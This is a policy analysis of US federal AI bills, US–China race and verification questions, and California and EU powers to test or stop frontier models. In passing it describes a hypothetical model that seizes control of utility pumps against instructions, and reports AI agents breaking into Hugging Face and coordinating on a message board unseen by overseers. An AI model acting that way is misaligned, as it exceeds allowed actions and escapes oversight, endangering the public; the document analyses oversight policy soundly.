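| On what evidence | A preliminary judgement, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The NSA's review and Tarn's own records | A determination that a covered incident occurred |
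| What officials can stop | Training, internal use and release | Release | Running the model and access to it |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Until Tarn carries out the recommendations | No end date in the bill |
| If officials miss a deadline | The order expires | Tarn can release the model | Tarn's appeal fails |

Under the Frontier Act, Tarn's verifier sees the test results and decides on 15 March that the risk is imminent. The commerce secretary receives the verifier's referral by 18 March and issues a provisional order on 20 March, which stops the release and Tarn's use of the model to build its successor. The order expires on 4 May, and a final order issued that day would last until 2 August. But the bill lets the secretary ignore the referral. The verifier might also decide that taking over a simulated utility is poor evidence of a risk to real ones.

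Under the American AI Security Act, Tarn gives the NSA the model on 1 April. The agency has 30 days to review it and can extend the review once, to 31 May. It repeats the water test and recommends that Tarn limit access to vetted users until Tarn fixes the problem. Tarn must comply before releasing the model. As MeriTalk describes the bill, though, the review concerns deployment, so Tarn can keep using the model to build its successor.

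The test result is not a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, so Tarn releases the model on 1 May. In June a real utility gives the model a maintenance job, and the model takes control of the pumps against its instructions. The homeland security secretary can then order a shutdown, which Tarn can carry out at once. If Tarn had published the weights, its switch would not stop copies running elsewhere.

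Only the Frontier Act would let officials act in March, and only the American AI Security Act would require Tarn to submit the model to a government agency before release. Congress could pass all three bills, but it would first have to reconcile the Kill Switch Act's emergency orders with the Frontier Act's provision that such orders can be issued only under that act. Even together, the bills would not slow the whole field. A Frontier Act order has to name the developer and the model, so Tarn's rivals could continue developing theirs.

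### When the government misses a deadline

Gottheimer and Lawler would let a developer release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time. This protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but late reviews could become common. If six companies each submitted one new or substantially modified model a month, the NSA would have about six reviews under way at any time with 30-day reviews, and about twelve if it extended them all to 60 days. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks this autumn. An administration that disliked the reviews could also understaff the agency, and models would then reach the public without a completed review.

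Under the Frontier Act, an emergency order expires unless the secretary renews or replaces it, so the restriction would lapse if the secretary acted late. A more serious gap is that inspections might never become mandatory. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the under secretary first licensed one able to do the work. If the under secretary never issued a licence, no company would have to admit a verifier.

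One of the bill's smaller rules would bar large developers, starting a year after enactment, from developing or running a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement in the form the under secretary prescribes. If the under secretary had not prescribed a form by then, developers would technically be unable to comply. The penalty is $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company of that size.

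The Kill Switch Act favours the government. A company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer. The company could still go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. That right would matter because the bill sets no end date for orders.

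The best rule probably depends on whether anyone could reverse the release. If the NSA is late reviewing a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could release it to a limited group, and officials could still demand changes when they finished. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a late review should hold up the release, because no one could recall them if officials later found a problem. That delay would burden the developer, so Congress would also need to let the developer ask a court to set a final date. Some delay is likely, since the 2026 biology policy was 321 days late, though officials finished the August testing framework on time.

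### Whether one law should do both

The main case for a single law is that testers and enforcers need each other, as Martijn Rasser argued after the June withdrawal. Under the Frontier Act, the verifier that watched Tarn's tests would report the evidence to the commerce secretary, who could act on it.

But the parts of a single law can take effect at different times. The Frontier Act's text does not appear to delay the secretary's emergency power, but the under secretary would have 180 days to write the first rules and set up incident reporting. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending would have a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor to check that they followed it. If the first licence were issued when the rules were due, these developers would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire the auditor.

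During the first months, the secretary could therefore stop a model before most of the oversight existed. The bill allows for this by requiring a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for one. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, but could appoint that person directly. For individual models, this comes close to "restriction first", although an order would expire and the company could challenge it. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the NSA could hold back a model only once the agency had a review system.

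Combining the two also makes a bill harder to pass, because a member who wants testing but fears giving a commerce secretary the power to stop a company must vote against both. Congress might pass compulsory incident reporting much sooner in a separate bill. The danger is that it then never passes a second law granting the power to stop companies, particularly if the first makes the public feel safe. To address this, Hawley and Blumenthal scheduled the next step by requiring a recommendation within 360 days, but Congress would be free to ignore it.

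Splitting the law in this way would be "framework first" in practice, but none of the members quoted here has argued for it on the ground that a pause must wait for a security framework. Gottheimer came closest to a national-security framework, but he said his bill "isn't about stopping AI", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Trahan promised protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). For the field as a whole, both statements are closer to "framework instead", though each sponsor would let officials hold back a particular model.

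Some Republicans proposed a different order of events. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and then Congress might put some of its rules into law. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Senator Todd Young asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers to help officials understand the threats. Neither proposal requires a framework to be completed before a pause.

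### What has blocked the bills

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September, citing China, and said the companies "can self-regulate". Senate Majority Whip John Barrasso saw no solution ready for a vote. Members of both parties had introduced bills, but none had enough support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

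A single senator can also stop a bill that its supporters are trying to pass quickly. In September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Paul cited risks and the need to better understand AI regulation, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a supportive article on a conservative site. His objection could apply to a testing law as much as to a shutdown power, so it is not a reason to pass one before the other. He presumably refused unanimous consent, in which case Senate leaders could still bring the bill up in the normal way if they were willing to spend the time.

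The longest-running dispute is over whether federal law should override state law, known as pre-emption. The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Opposition to pre-emption had already crossed party lines in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

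The sponsors narrowed the bill's bar on state rules in July. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. As late as September, Roll Call described a three-year limit on the bar, but the sponsors' summary gives no end date. The length matters because the bill's own requirements start slowly. If the bar took effect at once, states would lose the power to require audits long before the largest companies had to hire a federally licensed verifier.

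In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes such pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak. Both arguments are reasonable, and a compromise would be to keep each state rule in force until the matching federal duty begins. Companies would eventually get a single standard, and state rules would still protect the public if the federal regulator were late.

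Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz were working on another approach, a revision of a 2023 bill. Drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harm their models cause, according to unnamed sources in a Politico report that WLRN cites. Courts usually enforce such a duty after someone has been hurt. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop sooner, but only if someone with the right to ask has enough evidence to persuade the court. Without inspections or reporting, an outsider would rarely have that evidence for an unreleased model.

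### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to unofficial totals from Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI development. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, any bill that the current one has not passed will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

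Even on Wiblin's numbers, Democrats could not pass a strong law alone. If every Democrat voted for it, they would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans. Trump opposes new limits on AI, so a veto is a serious possibility.

Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, compulsory reports of incidents to Congress and kill switches could attract that many votes, though he is less sure of these than of export controls on China. He also says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. Such polls show broad sympathy, but a senator can't learn from them whether voters would accept a particular regulator or shutdown power. Wiblin expects that a much stronger law would need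 another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face.

Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 7 October she proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, set safety standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. The government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing a model, MeriTalk reports. Developers would have to report dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards and any loss of control over AI agents.

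Cantwell's outline goes further than Trahan's on testing, because the government would do some of it, but it is less specific about stopping a model. The audit before release implies that a developer who failed it would have to wait, but the published points give no official emergency power over training or internal use. If Cantwell combined her standards with the Frontier Act's orders, officials could test a model like Tarn's themselves and stop its internal use in March.

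Congress may fund parts of a framework before it settles that question. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISI into a spending bill or the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto. On 12 November, Senate appropriators released a plan with about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, including more than $60 million to fill critical posts. The agency would carry out the Kill Switch Act. If Congress approves that money and Trump vetoes the power to stop a model, Congress will have built part of the framework first because it lacked the votes to do both.

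## China and the case for an international agreement first

Congress could stop an American company from training a model, but not a Chinese one. Some opponents of a slowdown conclude that the United States should not limit its own developers until China accepts the same limit. On this view, even a good domestic framework would not be enough, and an international agreement would have to come first.

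### The race argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A country that slows down alone loses some or all of its lead.
2. The lead protects its security.
3. The other country will not slow down by itself, and might break a promise to do so.
4. Limits must therefore wait for an agreement that each side can check.

President Trump and his advisers make the first three claims. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wants the United States to stay ahead, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026) reports that his advisers fear China would promise restraint, break its word and use the time to overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,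 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump does not go on to the fourth step. He has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Someone who rejects domestic limits because China has not agreed to them, and also rejects an international agreement, opposes limits in any case. Anthropic's Dario Amodei comes closer to the full argument. He wants a deal with China before the longest delays but would accept shorter ones without it. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one company or country will have "a very difficult time holding" until both governments and the main developers negotiate together. His prediction is a reason to seek an agreement, but it does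 not prove that no company or country should adopt limits first.

The claim about security is only partly right. Better models help American defenders find and repair flaws before a foreign attacker finds them, but they do not protect a country from its own developers' mistakes. In July, an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A lead is also worth less if a foreign government can steal the model weights. Moving faster may make Americans safer if the main danger is a Chinese attack, but not if it is losing control of a very capable model, because that danger would then come sooner.

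It is also somewhat unclear how China would behave. Emily Feng, NPR's White House correspondent, notes that Chinese planning documents call for developing and applying AI as fast as possible, but that China arguably has no interest in building a model that could destroy humanity. She also points to a tension in American policy, because the White House says it must beat China but has approved sales of advanced chips to the country.

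### Guthrie, Lieu and Warner

Representatives Brett Guthrie and Ted Lieu discussed China and slowing AI development at a technology conference on 8 October 2026. Guthrie said a global pause would be difficult to enforce and could leave the United States behind. According to MeriTalk, he said that "China's not going to stop" and that lawmakers should therefore identify the immediate threat. He opposed both a moratorium and doing nothing, and wanted Congress to work on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Lieu agreed that slowing down was not an option, but complained that Congress had passed no comprehensive law, which left the states to write their own.

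Better verification would address only one of Guthrie's two reasons. If inspectors could reliably detect a secret training run, a global pause would be easier to enforce. But his statement that China will not stop is a forecast about what its leaders want, which inspections would not change. Neither he nor Lieu said that limits should wait for an agreement with China.

Guthrie and Lieu also accept one kind of limit that China has not matched. They want developers to be able to shut down a system that "goes rogue", and Lieu's bill would let officials order a company to slow, suspend or stop such a system, depending on how serious the incident was. A company that shut down its best model would lose some of its lead. Both men evidently think an emergency would justify that loss, so they disagree with supporters of a pause partly about how much evidence of danger the government needs before it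 acts.

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, holds that safety rules need not reduce the US lead in AI, a position that PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) summarises as better safety "without losing race to China". In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, an interview from mid-September, he called talk of human extinction "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year, and thought Britain's could serve as a template and China's might also be useful. He also wanted the United States to work with China, France, the United Arab Emirates and others.

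Warner's view is plausible for testing and security rules. A company can keep training its next model while officials examine the finished one, so a 30-day review delays sales by a month at most and research by less. Rules that make model weights harder to steal protect the US lead. But Warner was defending standards, and the same reasoning would not work for a halt to training. He and Guthrie could vote for the same testing law while disagreeing about how much to cooperate with China.

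### What a six-month pause would cost

How much the leading country would lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier.

Suppose that American companies stop all frontier development for six months and Chinese companies do not. Let *g* be the American lead in months when the pause starts, and *d* the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models. Chinese developers advance by 6 × (1 − *d*) months during the pause, so the American lead at the end is *g* − 6 × (1 − *d*). The table shows this final lead for three values of *d*, and for a fourth case in which Chinese developers can copy existing American models at full speed but cannot get past them.

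| Chinese developers during the pause | If the gap was 4 months | If the gap was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed (*d* = 0) | China leads by 2 months | The US leads by 1 month |
| Copy at full speed but cannot overtake | Level | The US leads by 1 month |
| Depend on new American models for half their progress (*d* = 0.5) | The US leads by 1 month | The US leads by 4 months |
| Depend on them for all their progress (*d* = 1) | The US leads by 4 months | The US leads by 7 months |

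The race argument is strong if Chinese developers are independent of the United States, because the pause would then erase nearly all of the American lead or put the country behind. If they are completely dependent on it, the pause would not reduce the lead.

A shorter pause is much safer. A complete stop of 90 days would leave a lead of one to four months even against an independent follower, although two such stops would shrink the lead as much as the six-month pause. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would shrink it less than a complete stop, because companies could keep working with their older models.

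All of these figures are based on cyber tasks only. China could be closer in biology or further behind in automating AI research, and automated research may matter most for who leads in a year. The institute tested open-weight models, so a Chinese company with a better unpublished model would be closer than the figures suggest. American companies have unreleased models too, which would make the real gap wider.

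The calculation may also overstate the loss, because it assumes the paused companies learn nothing for six months. A ban on large training runs would still let researchers improve their methods in small experiments, and they would use the improvements when training resumed.

### Whether Chinese models learn from American ones

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would pause advanced AI until a regulator exists. Casar claims that an American pause would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese models learn from American ones. This happens mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers.

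There is good evidence that Chinese companies try to improve their models by using American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that could do equally well without American models would be unlikely to do this. However, Anthropic supports tighter chip controls on China and so has an interest in making the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved.

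DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compared distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. DeepSeek trained one version of a mid-sized model on R1's answers and another by reinforcement learning. On an American mathematics competition, the distilled version scored 72.6% and the other scored 47%. Distillation was clearly the better method for a model of that size. But R1 is Chinese, so the result also shows that a Chinese company can build the stronger model it distills from. The researchers thought that going beyond the existing frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

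An older experiment found less benefit. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap with it on tasks that were rare in the training examples. Later developers had better models and methods, so the results from 2025 and 2026 probably deserve more weight.

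This evidence best fits the second row of the table. Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it get ahead. A six-month pause would do little to slow the copying if American companies kept selling their existing models, because Chinese developers would start the pause with four to seven months of American progress still to copy. Casar's claim would be more accurate for a pause of a year or two, because Chinese developers might then run out of things to learn from those models.

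The race argument is weaker against limits on release in particular, because a Chinese company cannot distil a model that it cannot query. Holding back a new model immediately prevents followers from training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for other reasons, but the decision probably made the model harder to copy.

A shortage of advanced chips may restrain Chinese developers more than a lack of models to copy. Nvidia's H200 is the best AI chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it builds its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne). On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips rented in overseas data centres. If these controls slow Chinese training, the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. The administration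 has not proposed using them that way, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new controls as a threat to the improvement in relations that any agreement would depend on.

### Whether a domestic limit makes an offer credible

Casar also claims that domestic limits would make an American offer to China credible. A government that asks its rival to stop while its own companies speed up appears to be protecting its advantage. If Congress had already made American companies stop, Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect a trick.

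China's reaction to the call for a slowdown gives this some support. Amodei's September essay proposed global coordination but also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (TechRadar). He objected to the hostility he saw in the proposal but did not rule out an equal limit on both countries. But an equal limit would still favour whichever country was ahead at the start, so a domestic pause would remove only some of China's reasons for suspicion.

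The best objection to Casar is that a country that has already paused frontier development has less to bargain with. China could catch up during the pause without signing an agreement. The Sanders–Casar pause would end when the new department had written its rules, so Chinese leaders could not shorten or extend it by cooperating.

The history of biological weapons supports both sides. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Going first did not prevent an agreement, and may have helped to produce one. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Nixon also gave up relatively little, because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, whereas the American government does not think that about AI.

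Congress could partly answer the objection by making the limit conditional. It could require American companies to pause for, say, 60 days, and let the president extend the pause only if China had begun a matching one that inspectors could verify. The United States would make a real but limited sacrifice first, and China would gain something by joining. Not everyone who favours a pause would accept this condition. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency", and wrote that it could not wait until 2027 (VOA).

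### What an agreement would have to check

During the Cold War, American satellites could count Soviet missile silos. Satellites today can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, so inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would need other evidence as well.

| What inspectors would need to know | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large groups of chips are | Satellite images, electricity records, export records, and optional software from Nvidia that checks a chip's location | A full count, including the chips China makes itself |
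| Whether the chips are training a model | Research designs for devices that log a chip's work | Tamper-resistant devices that both governments trust |
| Whether a developer's records are true | Methods for re-running small parts of a training run and comparing the results | Tests on frontier models, without exposing company secrets |
| What staff do with a finished model | Outside evaluators with partial access to some American companies | Similar access for each country in the other's companies |

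Research on training records shows how far methods for verifying an agreement have come. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training, and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would later pick some of the saved copies, repeat the short stretch of training that followed each one, and check whether the result matched the next copy. A developer that had trained a different model would find it very hard to invent a record that passed. But somebody would still have to make sure that the chips save accurate copies and that inspectors see every chip.

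Baker and colleagues (2025) were cautiously optimistic about verifying compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They identified six largely independent ways to do it, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, the others might still catch a violation. But they found that most of the technology had yet to be built or tested against someone trying to defeat it.

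The lower the limit on training compute, the better the inspections must be. A developer would need only about 1,600 modern AI chips to secretly reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations during a six-month pause. Those chips would use roughly two megawatts of power, which is easy to hide in an ordinary data centre. A training run a hundred times as large would need about 160,000 chips and more than 200 megawatts, and would be very hard to hide from anyone checking satellite images and electricity records.

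An agreement could therefore work without catching every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms control for President Reagan, considered verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By this standard, the United States could tolerate some secret training with 1,600 chips, as long as it would notice a training run large enough to erase its lead.

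Waiting could make verification easier or harder. It would give engineers time to build and test the monitoring devices. But advanced AI chips are easier to trace now, while a few companies outside China still make most of them. As China builds more of its own, foreign export records will cover a smaller share of its chips, and an accurate count will depend more on Chinese cooperation.

### The US–China dialogue

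The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on development. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). On the day President Xi Jinping visited the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

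The White House announced the results on 25 September. They included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a separate channel to help calm serious incidents. The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, from the Greek outlet InfoCom, 2026). Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

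China responded much more warmly to the AI dialogue with the United States than to the companies' call for a slowdown. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, though he wanted the United Nations to have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Trump is unlikely to agree to a central UN role, given his hostility to "globalist regulation".

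In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the next meeting between the two presidents would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Apparently, no one has reported a separate session of the dialogue.

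Bessent reported the main result on AI, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Xi made a broader and vaguer statement that both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

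Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding is evidence that the two countries can agree on a limit despite their rivalry, though Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". But the understanding requires little of either side, since neither has said that it wants machines to start a war, whereas a limit on training would require both to give up a great deal.

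The incident channel also depends on domestic oversight. A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI took until 20 July to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for more than a week, and Chinese officials might have suspected the American government. Faster detection and a legal duty to report would make the channel more useful. The exchange of testing methods has a similar problem, because the NSA's benchmarks for frontier models are classified. These problems are a good reason to build parts of a national framework before an international agreement, but not to delay a domestic limit.

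There is no draft agreement on the pace of AI yet, so unless supporters of "agreement first" press for one, their position has the same effect as opposing limits altogether. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

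## California, the European Union and the United Kingdom: powers outside national security

Most of the frameworks proposed in Washington rely at least partly on the security agencies. California and the European Union have given the work to civilian officials, and Britain has a government laboratory that can test models but cannot stop them. Some people want a national-security framework in place before a pause or slowdown. If a civilian framework would do as well, Europe already meets part of that condition, because officials there have had the power to restrict frontier models since 2 August 2026.

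### California: auditors before a shutdown power

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have combined oversight and restriction in one law. It would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" and accept clearer liability for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025.

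Later that year he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause theft or damage worth over $1 billion. They must also send the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally, so officials learn something about models that only the company can use. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency without giving the state control.

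SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). But CalMatters notes that an incident generally has to involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

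In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. OpenAI supported the bill that became the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Neither law seems to require developers to hire an auditor. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make outside checks compulsory, require a kill switch and widen the duty to report. Two of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed.

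He released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. They are not binding, and the legislature would have to turn them into law.

| Subject | The law in early December 2026 | The November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write and publish their own | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Rules and a registry for auditors | Compulsory testing by licensed auditors during training, development and deployment |
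| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Report within 48 hours, and report more kinds of incident |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | The state can order one immediately |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | The state can cap it, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |

Under California's proposal, state officials could order the shutdown of an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but that the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards. CalMatters'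 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for companies that refuse to act themselves.

This would let the state move about as fast as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did in June, under a standard of evidence that a judge could apply. It would not have stopped the July attack, because California could not have learned which company to call until a week after the attack ended.

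Unlike the shutdown power, the cap could slow frontier development even when no single model was causing an emergency. The governor's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, defines the target as AI that can design its own successor without human input. Almost every developer already uses AI to write code, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement takes a project outside the cap. They might count the experiments that no person approved, or limit the computing power that AI agents can use for research. Disclosure would show them what companies do now, so it makes sense to start it before choosing a number for the cap. The shutdown power needn't wait, because it doesn't depend on that number.

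The auditors are a weak point. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Under the recommendations, the state could revoke an auditor's licence, and legislators would consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assigning auditors would probably help more, since a company could no longer choose a lenient one.

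So California has followed the "framework first" order in practice, with transparency in 2025, auditors in 2026 and possibly restrictions in 2027. Newsom's veto was the main reason for the delay in restrictions, but he has not argued that they had to wait, and he now says he wants oversight "before it's too late". There is little sign that the slower route gave the state a better framework. Under the vetoed bill, compulsory audits would have started in January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face, although an auditor might still have missed the agents' message board, as OpenAI's leaders did.

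Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will almost certainly decide whether to sign them. Congress could also block much of the plan by passing the Frontier Act, which would bar states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties.

A California shutdown order might also conflict with the contracts or other arrangements that President Trump's June memorandum requires, which bar companies from disabling military AI without federal approval. A company could then have to break either the order or its contract. Federal courts would probably protect the military's copies of the model, so the state would do better to exempt them from the start.

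In the meantime, the state is using older law. In the same week as the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The case may establish that developers are liable for what their agents do during a test, but a judgment will come long after the harm.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act combines oversight with a power to restrict. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026.

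The Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of the most advanced models, those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American Sanders–Casar bill uses the same threshold but would make crossing it illegal until the new department had written its rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of systemic-risk models must address under the Act, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control.

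The Commission's AI Office can take up a case in stages:

1. It requests documents and other information, and can seek a fine for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, it evaluates the model itself. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of 60 independent scientists.
3. The Commission tells the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

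EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €30 billion in turnover could owe up to €900 million, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which is a surprisingly loose condition. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission has described its power to restrict models more narrowly. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A developer could challenge a decision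 in the EU's courts, which would probably expect the Commission to show why a milder measure was not enough.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information, and there is no sign that it has restricted any model. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

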